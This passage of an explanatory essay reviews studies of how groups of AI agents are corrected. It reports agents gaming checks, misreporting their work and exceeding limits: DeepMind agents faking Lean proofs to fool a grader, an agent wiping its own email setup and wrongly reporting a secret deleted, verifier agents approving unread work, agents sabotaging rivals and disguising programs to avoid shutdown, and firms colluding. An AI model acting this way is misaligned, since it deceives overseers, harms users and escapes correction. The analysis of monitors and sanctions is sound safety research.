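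The closest test in OpenAI's reports concerns standing instructions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of its previous level. OpenAI changed both together, so the system prompt may account for only part of the drop. Both were also in place from the start, before the agent had encountered a board full of peers urging it on.

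### Two accounts of the causes

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: agents cheated to earn a higher score, persisted at tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation, and adopted goals from one another. Wijk and colleagues largely agree, but they put more weight on the agents' willingness to help the group even at the expense of their own tasks. They also report that an OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned to collaborate in training, which may be why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions.

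The two accounts are less consistent about how unusual the events were. OpenAI's technical report describes a rare and unexpected combination of circumstances, but several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had shown a general tendency to improvise message boards since at least May. The scale of the attack may still have been exceptional.

The investigators did not assess OpenAI's remedies, which were outside their agreed scope. OpenAI could redact confidential material from their account, but they say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They received no payment other than free use of OpenAI's models.

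Besides the new monitoring, OpenAI is restricting network access, isolating risky agents more strictly, and training models to be wary of messages that arrive through unverified channels. OpenAI says it also tries to fix training examples that set impossible tasks, but that the scale of training makes it difficult to catch them all, so other agents will probably face the same temptation.

### People in the same channel as the agents

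Nobody at OpenAI was on the board with the agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, people and agents shared group chats on the messaging service Discord, so people could see a problem and respond at once. Shapira describes six agents running on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner with administrative control, but other researchers could also message it. The researchers deliberately ignored the software's security advice against letting untrusted people message an agent, so the study shows what can go wrong more than how often it does.

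The agents often complied with requests from people other than their owners. They ran commands, moved files and disclosed emails, and mostly refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. One researcher got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails by blaming it for a technical problem, claiming to be short of time and specifying the file format. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but forwarded the whole email with the number still in it.

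An agent could also put a promise to someone else ahead of its owner's interests. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. Ash later posted online that it could refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures".

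Someone trying to correct a group of agents may be able to stop one with a plausible request, even if they don't own it. This is convenient but also dangerous, because a stranger with an equally plausible request can start the agent again. An owner's correction doesn't automatically take priority over either request.

People also misjudged when to step in. One owner saw two agents replying to each other without end, panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that another person had been prompting them every few messages, so asking that person to stop would have been enough.

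The researchers then tried to create a real loop. They told two agents to answer each other's messages and add a question each time. The exchange lasted about an hour before the agents ended it themselves. In another test, an agent named Flux mistook its own posts for those of a second Flux. Ash correctly explained the confusion but did not step in, and Flux worked it out after about six minutes.

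Work outside the chat was harder to notice. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the job was done. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said that wasted resources would be a problem but left both programs running. Someone watching only the conversation would have thought nothing more needed to be done.

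Corrections from people did work in at least one ordinary case, but they took several days. The owners had told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. They first asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages. As in the study of drifting characters, a specific rule worked where a general instruction had not.

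### When feedback punishes the agent that follows the rule

People influence agents through the scores they give as well as the messages they write. OpenAI found that some of its agents had received full reward in training for cheating. One had to recreate a piece of software and instead copied the hidden original. Feedback can have a similar effect without retraining if an agent stores it in memory.

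*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens in the Stanford and Georgia Tech game, where two agents check each other's work. An agent that follows the rule has to reject everything, because the complete log never fits into the messages. After each task, the agent gets automatic feedback on whether its verdict was correct. Because the partner's work is correct 87% of the time, the agent is usually told that its rejection was wrong.

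A verdict that matches the truth earns 10 points. If *p* is the probability that the partner's work is correct, approving it unread earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.87, approving earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. The feedback accurately reflects whether the work was correct, but not whether the agent had grounds for approving it.

After every task, each agent writes itself a private note, which it reads in later rounds. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and began approving work without reading it. Its partner had reached the same conclusion. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first broke it. When an agent had rejected everything so far, it approved the next piece of work 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% of the time after other notes. With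 Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero.

The pressure also builds. In tests of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, an agent's chance of giving in rose from 30% after the first rejection marked as wrong to 83% after the third.

An obvious remedy is a larger penalty for approving faulty work, but the penalty has to grow as the agents get better. Suppose that approving earns 1 point if the work is correct and loses 1 + λ if it is faulty, while rejecting loses 1 point if the work is correct and earns 1 if it is faulty. Rejecting unread work then pays better only if

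λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

If the partner is right 87% of the time (*p* = 0.87), the extra penalty λ must exceed about 11. If the partner is right 95% of the time, λ must exceed 36. An agent therefore has the strongest reason to stop checking when its partner is reliable.

The game gave feedback automatically, but a busy supervisor could easily give the same kind, because checking whether a result was right is often quicker than checking whether an agent followed the procedure. At the electricity company, most complaints might turn out to be trivial. If the supervisor marks C down each time it delays closing a trivial complaint by reading it, C learns that D was right. A single chat message about treating customers fairly would have to outweigh a mark after every complaint.

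### Rewarding the evidence instead of the result

The remedy that Luo and colleagues propose, PROVE, retrains the agents with a reward that depends on what they had received before giving a verdict:

| What the agent received | Reward for approving | Reward for rejecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

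Without the log, rejecting is always better, however reliable the partner is. With the log, a correct verdict gets a higher reward than a blanket refusal, so the agent has a reason to ask for the log and read it. The method also rewards steps that lead to a verdict, such as a private note, which gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. The agent gets a separate reward for answering its own task correctly. In a comparison partway through training, leaving out this separate reward lowered the share of tasks solved from 86.7% to 80.8%.

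The researchers trained Qwen3.6 in 192 runs of six tasks each, drawn from 40 task sequences, and tested it on ten new sequences of ten tasks. The share of tasks in which both agents approved each other's work without the log fell from 65% to 1%, while the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before (86.5% against 87.0%). The improvement held when the researchers reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the message length limit. Even the doubled limit left too little room for the log.

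During these tests, the trained agents received the misleading feedback more than three times as often as before because they kept rejecting. They wrote notes loosening the rule after 32% of such feedback, down from 78%, and acted on those notes in 9% of cases, down from 72%.

The results were weaker when the researchers relaxed the limit enough for the agents to send the complete log. Trained agents still approved work without the complete log in 21% of verdicts, compared with 35% before training, as measured by a check that ignored formatting differences. A trained agent also did not improve an untrained partner. When the researchers paired the two, the trained agent approved work without the log in 8.5% of verdicts and the untrained one in 69%, about as often as when it was paired with another untrained agent. One agent that follows the rule can prevent joint approval, but its example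 does not correct the other agent while the feedback still rewards breaking the rule.

Correcting the feedback later may not be enough either. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment by Cahyono (2026) in which colluding agents kept approving unchecked work after the incentive was gone and they had new partners. If the electricity company changed how it scores complaints only after C had adopted D's shortcut, it might also have to remove the notes in which C justified that shortcut.

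PROVE needs a rule that software can check against records the agents cannot alter. The electricity company's complaints software could log whether an agent had opened a complaint before closing it. A person would still have to judge whether the agent treated the customer fairly.

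## Correction by the agents themselves, and rules with penalties

The agents in a group already read its messages, so they can object to a problem much sooner than a person could. In several recent cases they did so without being asked. Their objections helped mainly when they could also take some other action.

### A cheat that emptied the problem list

Six Google DeepMind researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026, and The Next Web described it in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library, to which the software added every proof the automatic grader accepted.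 The first accepted proof of a problem locked it for all the other agents. Each system prompt included a warning that the grader would detect any attempt to cheat and give it no credit.

The grader was much weaker than that. According to the technology site tbreak, it searched for forbidden keywords, checked that the agent hadn't altered the fixed parts of the file, and confirmed that the file compiled. It did not check whether the proof still proved the original statement. About an hour into the run, after the agents had honestly solved 37 problems, one called prover-theta found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement to make it trivially true. The library published the fake proofs automatically, and other agents that went there to learn techniques worked out the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted fake proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

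Only 9% of the agents cheated readily. Another 5% refused at first but then gave in, 24% objected, and 62% never noticed. The agents that gave in had seen fake proofs earn credit, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". They were also running out of time, since every fake proof left fewer problems for honest agents to solve.

### Why the objectors lost

An agent called prover-beta examined the library, recognised the fakes and alerted three others. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw in a test file but refused to exploit it. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others boycotted the task, asked the organisers to reopen the problems, or proposed better checks.

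The objectors were right about the fraud and outnumbered the cheaters by 24 to 14, but they did not stop it. In the opinion experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, a committed minority could win over a group because every agent kept choosing again. Here, a fake proof permanently removed a problem from the list, even if agents warned about it. The agents had no power to delete fake proofs or penalise cheaters. They sent complaints through what they believed was a channel to the organisers, but the researchers read them only after the run. The researchers, as quoted by tbreak, call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

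The warnings also reached too few agents. Most never noticed the cheating despite the posts on the public board, presumably because they were busy with their proofs. Neither The Next Web nor tbreak describes an agent that stopped cheating after a warning.

Agent C could end up in the same position in the electricity company's chat. If C objects and D carries on, the complaints D has closed stay closed. C's objection would have more effect if the complaints software let C put a closed complaint on hold until the supervisor reviewed it.

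### Open channels or silence

The DeepMind researchers argue against cutting agents off from one another to prevent such episodes. The Indian Express quotes their view that agents without legitimate channels set up unmonitored ones, so developers should offer attractive channels that people can audit. The message boards behind the Hugging Face attack fit this view. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports another case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote 18,000 posts on a German message board during a web-search task.

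The case study supports part of this argument. The objectors could find the fraud because the library was open to everyone, and they could warn others because the board was too. tbreak reports that the same split between cheaters and objectors appeared in independent runs. But the press accounts describe no runs without these channels, so they offer no comparison with silent agents. Without the library, most agents would have had to discover the trick for themselves, so the cheating might have spread more slowly. The study also can't show that agents with official channels stop building hidden ones, particularly when they have something to hide.

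As a middle course, an operator could keep the board open but hold each accepted proof back from the library until it passed a stricter check. This would slow the copying without silencing the objectors.

A person or a program also has to act on the agents' reports. OpenAI's new monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes, which would have been too late for a cheat that took 27 minutes. Software could instead stop awarding credit as soon as several agents reported the same flaw. Cheaters might then file false reports to delay their rivals, so the pause should be short and lead to a check of the reported flaw.

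### Conflicts that ended in a truce

Agents sometimes also correct their own behaviour, as some did in the experiment where three agents rewrote one program in different languages. Anthropic ran this conflict 120 times per model and watched each run for four hours. Some agents wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, then disguised their own programs to avoid being shut down in turn. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program report itself as the TypeScript version so that the rival's script would not stop it.

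Some conflicts ended when the agents realised that their rivals had contradictory orders and were not malicious. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed their malicious programs, explained the problem and asked for a human to intervene. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. If the misunderstanding kept the fight going, an operator could immediately tell the agents that the others are following orders too, and that the orders conflict. That might work better than asking them to be civil, but Anthropic did not test it.

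Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but the agents could still do harm before reaching one. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others and only later restored their access. Most conflicts with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours, which is still a long time for agents to be sabotaging a company's software.

Operators may also not want a truce. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. The Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. When it won, the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them. The contest was peaceful, but the agents made a decision that their users should have made. They could have avoided this by asking for a human to step in. Anthropic doesn't report how often the agents asked, and in the Hugging Face attack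 almost no agents considered it.

### When one agent has the right facts

For a group to correct itself, an agent that knows better has to speak up and the others have to listen. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also knew facts that should have been enough to show which was right. In 400 discussions per model, the majority chose correctly about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. Guessing would have given 50%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the errors came from the discussion. In similar human groups, people often keep quiet about what only they know, or don't press it once the others agree on something else.

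Agents can also trust a colleague too much. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy on the route task fell to 62% with the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with Mythos 5.

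These two weaknesses call for opposite remedies. An agent that is more suspicious of everyone would believe fewer lies, but it would also be harder for a lone objector to convince. Anthropic points out that human societies have institutions that address both problems, since reputation discourages lying and courts protect a single witness. Agents mostly have no comparable institutions.

### Complaints without votes on Moltbook

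Moltbook gives its agents some of these tools, including upvotes, downvotes and a reputation score. Studies of the site seem to conflict on whether its agents police one another.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents reacted to a flood of automated posts trading a token called mbc-20. These made up 57% of more than a million posts in the site's first month, and 96% of all posts on 9 February. In 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood and classed 305 as complaints. Among the communities that discussed the flood, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 that had received the spam and 30 of the 60 that had not. The researchers conclude that agents enforce norms even beyond their own communities.

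The earlier study *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts. It identified instructions by words such as "run" and warnings by words such as "unsafe", so it may have misclassified many posts. Its data also don't show whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

By contrast, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Agents cast 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Posts received less than one downvote for every hundred upvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit. The ten accounts that produced the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

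Both findings can be true because the studies counted different actions. An agent that complains in a new post adds to Feng and colleagues' total without casting a downvote. There was also only about one complaint for every 2,000 spam posts, too few to noticeably affect site-wide figures. This ratio is approximate because the researchers removed duplicate complaints and did not search the cryptocurrency communities.

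Moltbook's instructions help explain why agents wrote more than they voted. Every 30 minutes, each agent fetched a checklist from the site and worked through it. The checklist covered reading, commenting and posting, but the advice to upvote good posts was in a separate file. After Moltbook added upvoting to the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Zerhoudi and colleagues see this as a sign that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step they must carry out. But the rise is small, and the data cover only four days after the change.

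Limits on what agents could do appeared to have a larger effect. When Moltbook capped new agents' activity on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 33 to 4. Some of that drop may have come from a change in the kind of agents joining, because the token spam peaked a day later and spam accounts mostly post without commenting.

Moltbook also added a written rule against promoting cryptocurrency in its largest community. Such posts then fell by 83%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues count as a success. But activity fell across the whole site at the same time, and cryptocurrency's share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. That share later rose above 50%, after other changes to the site. The written rule seems to have done little by itself.

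Neither Feng and colleagues nor Manik and Wang measured whether objections changed what the offending agents did next. Agents often didn't object to hostile material at all. Feng and colleagues found that agents tended to withdraw instead of escalating, but that conflict early in a thread made later conflict more likely. An agent that withdraws doesn't add to the hostility, but it leaves the hostile post unanswered for the next reader.

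### A written ban and a ban with fines

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose penalizing agents that break the rules they receive. An operator publishes a "governance graph" that sets out who may do what, what evidence counts as a violation and the penalty for each violation. Software outside the agents applies it. The agents do not have to share the values behind a rule, as long as following it serves their goals better than breaking it.

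A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), expresses this as

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from breaking the rule. If cheating earns an extra 300 dollars and the monitor catches half of it, the penalty has to cost at least 600. The warning to DeepMind's mathematical agents failed this test because *p* was close to zero for anyone using the trick, and the agents could see that.

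The companion paper tested the idea on pairs of agents that ran competing firms. Both firms could make the same two products, and in each round they decided how much of each to produce. The price of a product was

*P* = α − *Q*/β,

where *Q* is the total that both firms produced and α and β are fixed. More supply therefore meant a lower price. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices and profits. They could collude by each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to the rival.

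The researchers measured this in two ways. They measured how far one firm dominated a product by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. They measured how far a firm specialised by dividing the standard deviation of its output across the two products by the average, which gives 0 if it makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one. They compared both figures with the values expected from independent, profit-maximising firms, and graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

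Some pairs of firms had no rule against collusion. Others had a written ban in every prompt, along with a notice that they might be monitored. For the remaining pairs, a program without a language model checked the quantities against fixed thresholds. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit and, as a last resort, a suspension. Each firm could read its own status, its rival's status and how to return to good standing. Each arrangement was run 90 times with three models, in same-model and mixed pairs.

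| Result | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, but its effect varied by model. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Monitoring and sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

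The threat alone was not enough. The program had to intervene in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Suspension is an awkward penalty in a market with two firms because it temporarily leaves the other firm with the whole market.

### What the fines may not explain

In every round, the monitored firms read a notice with their current status and advice to diversify across products, in addition to facing penalties. The written ban also prohibited specialisation, but its text stayed the same whatever the firm did. In the study of agents that drifted out of character, specific corrections worked much better than general reminders, so the notices could account for some of the improvement. Separating the effect of the notices from that of the fines would require another group that received the notices without any fines.

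The program also looked for much the same patterns that the researchers later used to grade collusion, so an agent could have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed thresholds. The firms' profits fell by about 16% compared with having no rule, which fits with less collusion, but part of that fall may be due to the fines. Comparing the prices customers paid would have given better evidence.

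Collusion in this market is also unusually easy to punish, because a program can calculate it from a few numbers and a fine matters to an agent instructed to maximise profit. Hostility towards people cannot be calculated this way, and an agent that answers complaints has no profits to lose. The electricity company could still penalise D for closing complaints unread, by having the software reopen them and deduct them from the number D had completed. D would then gain nothing from closing them unread, but it could still open every complaint and answer rudely.

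### Who should hold the power to punish

The DeepMind researchers want agents to have more say in enforcement. They recommend rules that the agents help to make and penalties that increase with repeated offences, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. In their experiment, this might have let the 24% of agents who objected remove the fake proofs. The researchers have not reported testing this approach.

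Such powers could also make a conflict worse. Many of the agents in Anthropic's experiment shut out colleagues who were only following orders. A majority that has adopted a bad rule could also punish the agent that still follows the good one. If B and D could vote to suspend C for working too slowly, the electricity company would lose the one agent that reads its complaints.

An operator can reduce this risk by letting agents report a violation without letting them decide the penalty. In the market experiment, neither firm could fine the other, and the program recorded every penalty along with the evidence for it. In the company's chat, C could flag a complaint that D had closed, and the software could check its log to see whether D had opened it. The software would penalise D only if the log confirmed the report, and the supervisor would handle cases the log could not settle.
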